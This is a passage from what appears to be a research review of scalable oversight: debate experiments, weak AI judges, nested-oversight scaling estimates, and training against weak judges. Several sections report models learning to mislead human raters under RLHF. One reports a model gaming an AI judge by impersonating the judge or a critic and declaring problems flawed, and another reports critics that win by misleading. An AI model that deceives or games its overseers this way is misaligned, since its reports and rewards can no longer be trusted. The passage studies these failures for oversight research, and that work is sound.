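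This experiment is a poorer imitation of debate because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate relies on such replies. The longer speeches also contained an extra relevant reason with supporting facts, so a judge who gave weight to that reason was not necessarily being tricked.

The judges did badly even without manipulation, identifying the culprit in about 51% of the debates that nobody had rewritten, which is no better than chance. These cases were hard because the researchers had chosen as the innocent suspect the person readers of the original puzzle were most inclined to blame. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate helped, hurt or made no difference.

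Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Liu and colleagues treat this gap as an advantage for the first speaker. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, and there were only four stories, so the true accusation may just have come first in the two easier ones.

Few people could tell they were being manipulated. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed biased arguing, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. These people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the technique may have protected them, or they may have found fault with the side because they had already decided against it.

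People who said they were familiar with the technique were no better at resisting it. Confidence was a useful signal for Carro's judges, but not for these participants. Those who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

### How AI judges did on the same debates

All three recent studies also tested AI models as judges. In Rahman's study, GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself with 69.8% accuracy, almost the same as human judges. When prompted to adopt a human judge's background and COVID-19 beliefs, it reached 78.5% if the debaters were told about this persona and 77.3% if they weren't. But GPT-4o was no weaker than the debaters, and it may have been able to answer many of the questions without the debate. A much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 70.7%, 19 points higher than with consultancy.

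Carro's AI judges had less to gain from debate, since most of the larger ones chose the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time before reading the debate. After reading it, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second.

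People and models also responded differently to debate when they started with a false belief. The accuracy of human judges who held one rose from 20% to 44%. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same false beliefs in its instructions, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. This is weak evidence that AI judges are harder to persuade than people, because the model may have been following an instruction to keep to a point of view.

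Liu's six AI judges gave the correct verdict 54% of the time in the ordinary debates. Their accuracy averaged 78% when the true side used a technique and 28% when the false side did. Verdicts therefore shifted by about 25 points towards the side using the technique, nearly three times the shift among people. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the researchers had kept only the debates that swayed at least one model.

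The order of speeches matters in other ways too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before an AI judge. The judge favoured the second speaker when that debater could reply to the first within the same round. Models were also more persuasive when they defended the position they had preferred before the debate. That fits the hope that honesty is an advantage in debate, but these questions had no right answers, so the verdicts could not be checked.

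### Quotations, logic or style

Accuracy was highest where judges could rely on quotations. The table leaves out Parrish's experiments and gives the human judges' accuracy in the others.

| Experiment | Gap | Reliable quotations? | After debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Information | Yes | 84% | Consultancy, 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Information | Yes, but fewer | 78% | Consultancy, 80% |
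| Khan and colleagues | Information | Yes | Up to 88% | Consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainly information | No, judges could not open the sources | 70% | Consultancy, 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, judging alone | Closest to skill | No | 58% | Consultancy, 49% |
| Liu and colleagues | Information | No | 52% | None |

Quotations can't explain all of the difference in results, because the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the questions were not equally hard, and Liu's participants could not ask the debaters anything. But a verified quotation does give a judge evidence that a dishonest debater can't fabricate. In Michael's comparison of human and AI debaters, the AI debaters quoted less and judges did worse with them, which also suggests that quotations help.

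Style clearly influenced Liu's judges, but it is unlikely to explain why Carro's judges moved towards the truth much more often than away from it. In Carro's debates, the same model wrote both sides under the same word limit, and the researchers varied which side came first. The main remaining difference was what each side claimed, so the judges must have been responding to something in the content.

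That doesn't necessarily mean they followed the logic. Someone who reads that Concorde carried passengers in 1976 may remember seeing a picture of it. The true account can also include real dates and names, which can make it sound more convincing. Carro and colleagues tested how far the benefit extended by asking 89 people, after the debate, about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which could be the result of guessing in a group that small.

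Liu's participants could explain their choices, and some of these explanations look like careful reasoning. In a story about a stolen necklace, the clue to the thief was the dents her pointed heels had left in the carpet, while the innocent suspect had a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. However, anyone who had chosen the woman would naturally have mentioned her heels. In a story about a missing football player, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

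The case for debate when judges lack skill rather than information therefore rests almost entirely on Carro's experiment. Michael's and Khan's results concern texts hidden from the judges, and Rahman's judges lacked both the sources and the training to assess them. Carro's judges improved without a text to rely on, but they were still wrong about 40% of the time. Many of their questions also depended on a single fact, such as whether a laboratory had produced a record amount of fusion energy, that anyone could have checked with a search engine in a minute.

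In a harder test, people would judge a debate about a step in a derivation or a flaw in a program, where looking up a fact would not be enough. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, which had a problem with obfuscated arguments, came close to this, but the debaters were people. No layperson judged such a debate in any of the experiments described here with AI debaters and human judges.

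## Can a weaker AI model take the human judge's place?

The harder tests of debate, such as judging an argument about a flaw in a program, have mostly used AI judges instead of people. Researchers pick a judge that is weaker than the debaters and treat the difference between them as a competence gap. This is cheap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran and judged 976 debates about programming problems for an estimated $58, excluding the cost of producing the answers under debate. Recchia's freelancers needed several weeks to answer 48 questions each.

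Some researchers use an AI judge as a stand-in for a person, and others want to know whether it could replace one. Developers already use models instead of people to rate outputs in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Showing that a model is a good stand-in takes different evidence from showing that it is a good replacement. A stand-in has to accept the same wrong answers as people and benefit from the same kinds of help, so a model that was more accurate than any person would be a poor one. A replacement doesn't have to resemble a person, but it has to be accurate even when the system is trying to fool it.

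### Debate compared with no help

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest early test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 two-choice questions from each of nine question sets and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. In three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, so the judge faced an information gap. In another five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters saw the same material, so any gap was in skill. The last set included pictures.

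Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The same judge answering alone is a tougher comparison.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, same material |
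|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges are the most informative, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped both judges when it gave them access to a text they could not otherwise see, and helped little or not at all when it did not. Letting the judge read the text worked better than any debate about it.

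Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the AI argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people would use such a system. A lone consultant persuaded the judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same for debate and consultancy, except on the hidden articles, where consultancy did better. Debate is therefore worth using in this setting mainly when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

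Longer debates did not help. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them worse, possibly because they relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some weak judges but not others. In their version of debate, one model, the proposer, answers a question and defends its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to argue for something it thinks is false. The judge sees the question, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer but there is no critic.

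They used programming problems, which could be checked with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. In each of the five pairs of models, the judge came from the same family as the debaters but was worse at solving the problems.

Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1. This measure averages a score for identifying right answers and a score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' own summary of the work, objected that one random guesser can score much higher than another on macro-F1, depending on how often each says "correct". But the published error counts also show a gain in plain accuracy. The table gives approximate figures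 calculated from those counts.

| Debater and judge | Judge, seeing only the answer | Critic | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Catch rate, consultancy | Catch rate, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 76% | 91% | 81% | 92% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 63% | 78% | 70% | 81% | 30% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programs | 78% | 89% | 80% | 88% | 39% | 67% |
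| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programs | 83% | 80% | 82% | 83% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programs | 75% | 76% | 76% | 78% | 62% | 57% |

In the first three pairs, the catch rate rose by more than 20 points and the false alarm rate did not rise. Even so, most of the judges' remaining mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong answers after a debate. All five judges were more accurate than if they had accepted every answer, which would have scored between 61% and 74%. However, they only had to recognise wrong answers, not supply better ones.

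Debate helped where the critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge at this, and in the smaller Qwen pair the two were about equal, so the judge had little to gain from the critic. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this alone was not enough to make debate help.

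The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs also checked less for themselves. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and note whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairs, the judge had done so at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. No person checked Claude's labels, but a drop this large is unlikely to be an artefact. The drop resembles automation bias in people, since the judge often stopped examining the answer once another model had assessed it.

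### One objection checked and one ignored

One of the programming problems asked for a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number. The proposer's program set the minimum total at the number of points, but the true minimum is almost twice that. With three points, for example, it is five. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge checked the program against the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of three, found that this was impossible, and rejected the program.

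The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity. A program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic named that input. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program handled zero correctly through a special rule, but the program contained no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. Giving the judge a second consultant, who defended a separate answer, did not produce the same benefit. A single independent check therefore gave almost the same benefit as a debate with fewer messages, at least for models not trained to debate.

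This makes the experiment weak evidence for debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. The reader who questioned the measure also called the set-up a "scaffolded grader", and the researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial. The judges' accuracy after a debate was within about three points of the critic's, so the experimenters could have just asked the critic. A judge is most useful when the critic might mislead it, but nobody had told these critics to lie.

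Part of the gain in the larger Qwen pair also came from the instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and look for an input on which the program would fail. The judge sometimes made up a failure, and once rejected a correct program even though the line above the supposed bug prevented it. With simpler instructions, the judge's verdicts without a critic improved, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With both simpler instructions and a judge as large as the debaters, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be chance.

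### Measuring the critic's advantage in advance

Elasky and colleagues recommend two checks before relying on debate for a new kind of task. The first uses a small sample of answers that people have already marked as right or wrong. The critic agrees or disagrees with each answer, and the judge evaluates the same answers without seeing any arguments. If the critic is not clearly more accurate than the judge, debate is unlikely to help. The second check is to run some short debates and read them to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or just summarises them.

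The sample has to be large enough to show a difference. Suppose the critic is right and the judge wrong, or the reverse, on a fifth of the answers. By a standard calculation, 200 answers would usually be enough to detect an 11-point advantage but not a 3-point one. Comparing catch rates and false alarm rates separately would also help, since a critic that objects to everything would catch every error but also flag every correct answer.

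The marking also has to be right. Elasky and colleagues' AI reviewers found problems with the instructions or tests in 57% of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. A critic that predicted the test result would get credit for finding an error in a correct program.

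Like sandwiching, this audit works only on tasks where someone can already grade the answers, so people have to assume that the critic keeps its advantage on tasks where no one can.

Five pairs are also too few to establish that the critic's advantage is what matters. In a June 2026 update that adds mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues instead interpret the result as showing that the judge needs a minimum level of ability. The two explanations are hard to separate, although the gpt-oss judge, which gained nothing, was the most accurate of the five before it received any arguments.

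Very weak judges may need a different method. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges' results about 3% worse. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that experiments designed around debate do not generalise to other methods, and propose a common benchmark for comparing them. Most of the debates in these experiments were free-form, meaning that no rule forced the debaters to narrow their dispute to one checkable step. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable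 oversight strategy*.

### What happens as the gap widens

A method that works for a judge slightly weaker than the system may fail for a much weaker one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it.

They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's score in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

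1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with an equal score wins 50% of the time, one 400 points behind about 9%, and one 800 points behind about 1%. Each model also had a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. A general gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven. The gap in a particular game may not be 400 points, so the researchers fitted lines showing how skill at each game rose with general ability.

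They then estimated how often nested oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each work 85% of the time would all succeed only 52% of the time. The table shows the estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
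|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, through discussion and votes, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberately hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would win half of the debates. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher figure doesn't show that it is safer. All four estimates fall further as the gap between overseer and system grows.

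These percentages are extrapolations from simplified games and should not be read as forecasts. For instance, many of the hidden backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the escaping AI was only playing a role. The way skill changed with general ability is more informative. In the main debate test, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. When their backdoors did work, stronger models were no more likely to hide them successfully.

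A 2026 variation on Irving and colleagues' image experiment made the advocates stronger but kept the same judge. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of a picture's 36 squares, and the advocates were search programs that chose those four. The harder a lone consultant searched for persuasive squares, the less often the judge was right. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. When an opponent chose half of the squares, accuracy stayed roughly level, but averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares worked almost as well as debate. When the experimenters trained the judge on the squares that the advocates actually chose, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy. An opponent seems to have protected a judge that could not learn from being fooled, which is a smaller benefit than complexity theory predicts.

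### Do AI judges fail where people fail?

If AI judges and people make the same mistakes, cheap experiments on AI judges can show how well people would do. But adding an AI judge to a human panel would then give little protection. Suppose a person and a model each catch 60% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones, and an answer is sent back if either rejects it. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84% of the wrong answers and reject 19% of the right ones. If their mistakes are identical, the figures stay at 60% and 10%.

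Some evidence suggests that AI and human judges respond alike. Quanta Magazine reports that in the hidden-story debates by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI judges were right 76% of the time with persuasive debaters and 54% of the time without a debate. Human judges in the same project also did well. Liu and colleagues selected manipulated detective-story debates because they swayed AI judges, and these debates also swayed people, though much less.

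Other results give reason to doubt that a model can stand in for a human judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on unfamiliar science, debate helped people but not most of the AI judges. However, many of the larger models already knew the answers, so they were poor stand-ins for people who did not. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the mistakes of a person and a model overlapped less than those of two models.

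An AI judge can therefore help find weaknesses, such as a preference for longer speeches, that researchers should then test on people. It is a poor guide to how large the effect on people will be, or to whether a method that fails with a weak model would also fail with a person. None of these studies reports whether the same individual debates misled both people and models, which is what someone assembling a mixed panel would most need to know. Researchers could find out by giving people and models the same debates and counting how often both accept the same wrong answers.

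When a model replaces human judges, it matters more whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it judges. All five of Elasky's judges came from the same model family as the debaters. If the whole family has learned a misconception, the proposer may state it, the critic endorse it and the judge accept it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which also used a judge similar to the model it supervised, warns that people overseeing a far more capable system may fail in different ways.

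Using models from several developers may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. On panels that mixed models from three companies, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after the discussion. On panels of seven copies of one model, it went from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. On panels of three copies, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. On mixed panels of three, lone judges gave up a right answer 19% of the time and corrected a wrong one 26% of the time.

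## What does a system learn from a judge weaker than itself?

In most of the experiments so far, the judge's verdict did not affect later answers. Dratsch and colleagues chose which wrong suggestions their radiologists saw, and most of the AI debaters were not trained on the judges' verdicts. But if a developer trains a system by rewarding answers that a judge approves, each wrong answer the judge accepts makes similar answers more likely, and each one the judge catches makes them less likely. This training pushes the system towards the particular mistakes its judge misses, unlike the accidental mistakes of a decision aid.

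### How reward changes the mix of errors

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 600 are right. Of the 400 wrong answers, 200 contain a blatant error, which the judge catches 80% of the time, and 200 contain a subtle error, which the judge catches 20% of the time. The judge also rejects 10% of the right answers. The developer trains the system to reproduce the mix of answers the judge approved, then repeats the process.

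| | Right | Blatant error | Subtle error | Judge approves | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 200 | 200 | 74% | 50% |
| After one round | 730 | 54 | 216 | 84% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 781 | 13 | 206 | 87% | 24% |
| After three rounds | 808 | 3 | 189 | 88% | 21% |

The judge is still as good at spotting each kind of error as it was at the start, but its overall catch rate has fallen because the errors it could spot have almost disappeared. The system is now right 81% of the time instead of 60%, but having the judge review its answers no longer helps. For review to beat accepting every answer before training, the judge's catch rate had to be 1.5 times its false alarm rate, and it was five times. After three rounds, it would have to be 4.2 times, and it is about twice.

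The outcome is worse on questions the system can't answer correctly. If all 1,000 answers are wrong, half blatantly and half subtly, three rounds leave 15 blatant errors and 985 subtle ones. Approval rises from 50% to 79% while accuracy stays at zero. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the system had learned the subject.

This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. The problem can also be worse in real training than in the example, because the system may find new errors that the judge misses even more often. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A low catch rate is therefore likely to do more damage in training than a high false alarm rate.

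### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave the first systematic demonstration of this problem with human judges. They trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and another to write programs. For each model, people then judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training.

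The 35 people who judged the story questions were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the story in front of them but only three minutes per question. The ten who judged programs were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

During training, the rewards came from a reward model instead of these people, as is usual in RLHF. A reward model is a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests supplied with the problem, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests.

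| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Verdicts wrong before | Verdicts wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later errors were harder to catch even on the same questions. In the first case, people ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

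The errors had also become harder to notice. Before training, the story model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read, so the judges relied more on testing it, and some wrong programs passed all of the judges' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program, but only the earlier program failed the judges' tests.

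When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem. The study did not compare judges of different ability, so it can't show whether specialists would have been harder to mislead.

### A dispute about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems in the code behind these results. During training, the story model was given only the opening of each story, which by GPT-4o's assessment was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

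Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they again removed most of each story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

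Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong. They said that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software. They had also withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also found that the training software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not test how much this mattered. So Wen's finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands, but it is uncertain how often and how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

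The faulty set-up resembles the example in which every answer is wrong. The story model usually couldn't work out the right answer, so training mostly rewarded persuasiveness. A developer can fix this by giving the model the whole story, but no such fix exists when a problem is too hard for the system.

### When the judge is also a model

Similar selection can happen with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics by having it answer questions, judge its own answers and learn to prefer the ones it had accepted. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model was allowed to reason and was right more than three-quarters of the time, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about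 9 to 13 percentage points.

The errors also got past models that were not used in the training. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after.

One remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. Zhou's judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, whereas it still accepted 72% when it was just told to solve the problem itself and compare the results. A judge that actually commits to its own answer first will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. But Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. A judge that could solve only 30% might make the same mistake as the system much more often, so this remedy offers the least assurance where the skill gap is widest.

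Training does not always make the rewarded errors more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write short programs, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). The original tests consistently accepted certain wrong programs. These consistent mistakes ought to do more harm than random marking errors, which tend to cancel out over many attempts.

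Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow over 400 training steps. Models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than models trained with the larger set. The models already produced the same wrong outputs before training, so training seems to have kept existing errors rather than adding new ones. The number of subtle errors in the table above barely changes either. Zhang's largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model. A more capable system might learn to exploit weak tests.

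### Learning more than the teacher knows

A system trained by a weaker judge can also end up better than the judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small model label a set of questions, then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. In nearly every case, the larger model became more accurate than the small one.

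Their explanation is that the strong model already knows a lot about the task, and the labels mainly show it what to do with that knowledge. A student who reads French fluently could learn to sort French reviews into positive and negative from a teacher who gets a quarter of them wrong. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern the student can easily learn, it is simpler for the student to predict the labels from what the reviews mean than to learn the teacher's errors.

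Burns and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from true labels instead of the teacher's. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same measure.

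On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models when it learned from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. In chess, students recovered more than 40% of some small gaps but almost nothing when the teacher was very weak. Adding models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped in chess but made little or no difference elsewhere.

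The results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for systems well beyond human ability.

A student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited training data, a student that matched the teacher's labels perfectly would reproduce every error and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap was large. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student finished its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires the true answers.

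The student copied fewer of the teacher's errors when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones.

Human errors may be easier to copy. Advanced models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may be able to predict very well what a person would say, including that person's mistakes. The experiment may also have been too easy because the strong models had already been trained on examples of people doing similar tasks well. No such examples would exist for a task that no person can do.

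*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports part of this picture mathematically. It finds that the main limits come from the teacher's quality and the student's training objective. The teacher's confidence matters as well as its accuracy. The paper also warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. For one class of problems and under certain assumptions, it proves that the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

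These results come from training that put less pressure on the judge than the training in Wen's experiment. Burns's teachers labelled a fixed set of examples, and the students did not search for answers that the teachers would overrate. That search happens during reinforcement learning, which Burns and colleagues deliberately left out. Their work shows that a weak judge's knowledge need not limit what a system learns, but it does not show that the judge stays accurate when a system is trained to win its approval.

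### Adding an opponent

Debate is one proposed defence against such a system. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained small models to debate questions about stories the judge could not see. The judge was an AI trained on human verdicts, and its confidence in a debater's answer served as the reward. Training the debaters to win made the judge four percentage points more accurate, but training a model to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

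After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much text. The consultants appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches were repeated from their first. The debaters' skill carried over almost completely to a different judge, while the consultants seemed to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

The gain did not seem to come from refuting lies, because judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. The judge in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment was also a more powerful model than the debaters and lacked only the story, so the experiment tested a gap in information rather than ability.

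### A frozen judge and a model that overtakes it

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) comes closer to a skill gap between model and judge. They trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

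In the simpler version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the vote, and its reward as critic was the share of unfavourable votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

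Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

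With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with training on true answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth.

That percentage is not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, who measured from the teacher's own accuracy. On their scale, the model recovered about 56% of the gap with the judge alone and 76% with the critic. So the model learned a good deal from the judge before learning to exploit it.

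The gain in peak accuracy was only two points, and the stability matters more in practice. A developer without true answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, and may go on training while the reward rises and the system gets worse. But some of the stability may come from slower learning, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

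### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. According to the team's blog post, the model's accuracy also collapsed. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. These limits prevented the collapse, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

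Even short critiques were not especially honest. Some pointed out skipped steps in the solution, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem. Most critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training they rarely did, because they received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The blog post compares the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and accepts that it may lie, since developers would keep only the model's first answer and discard the debate.

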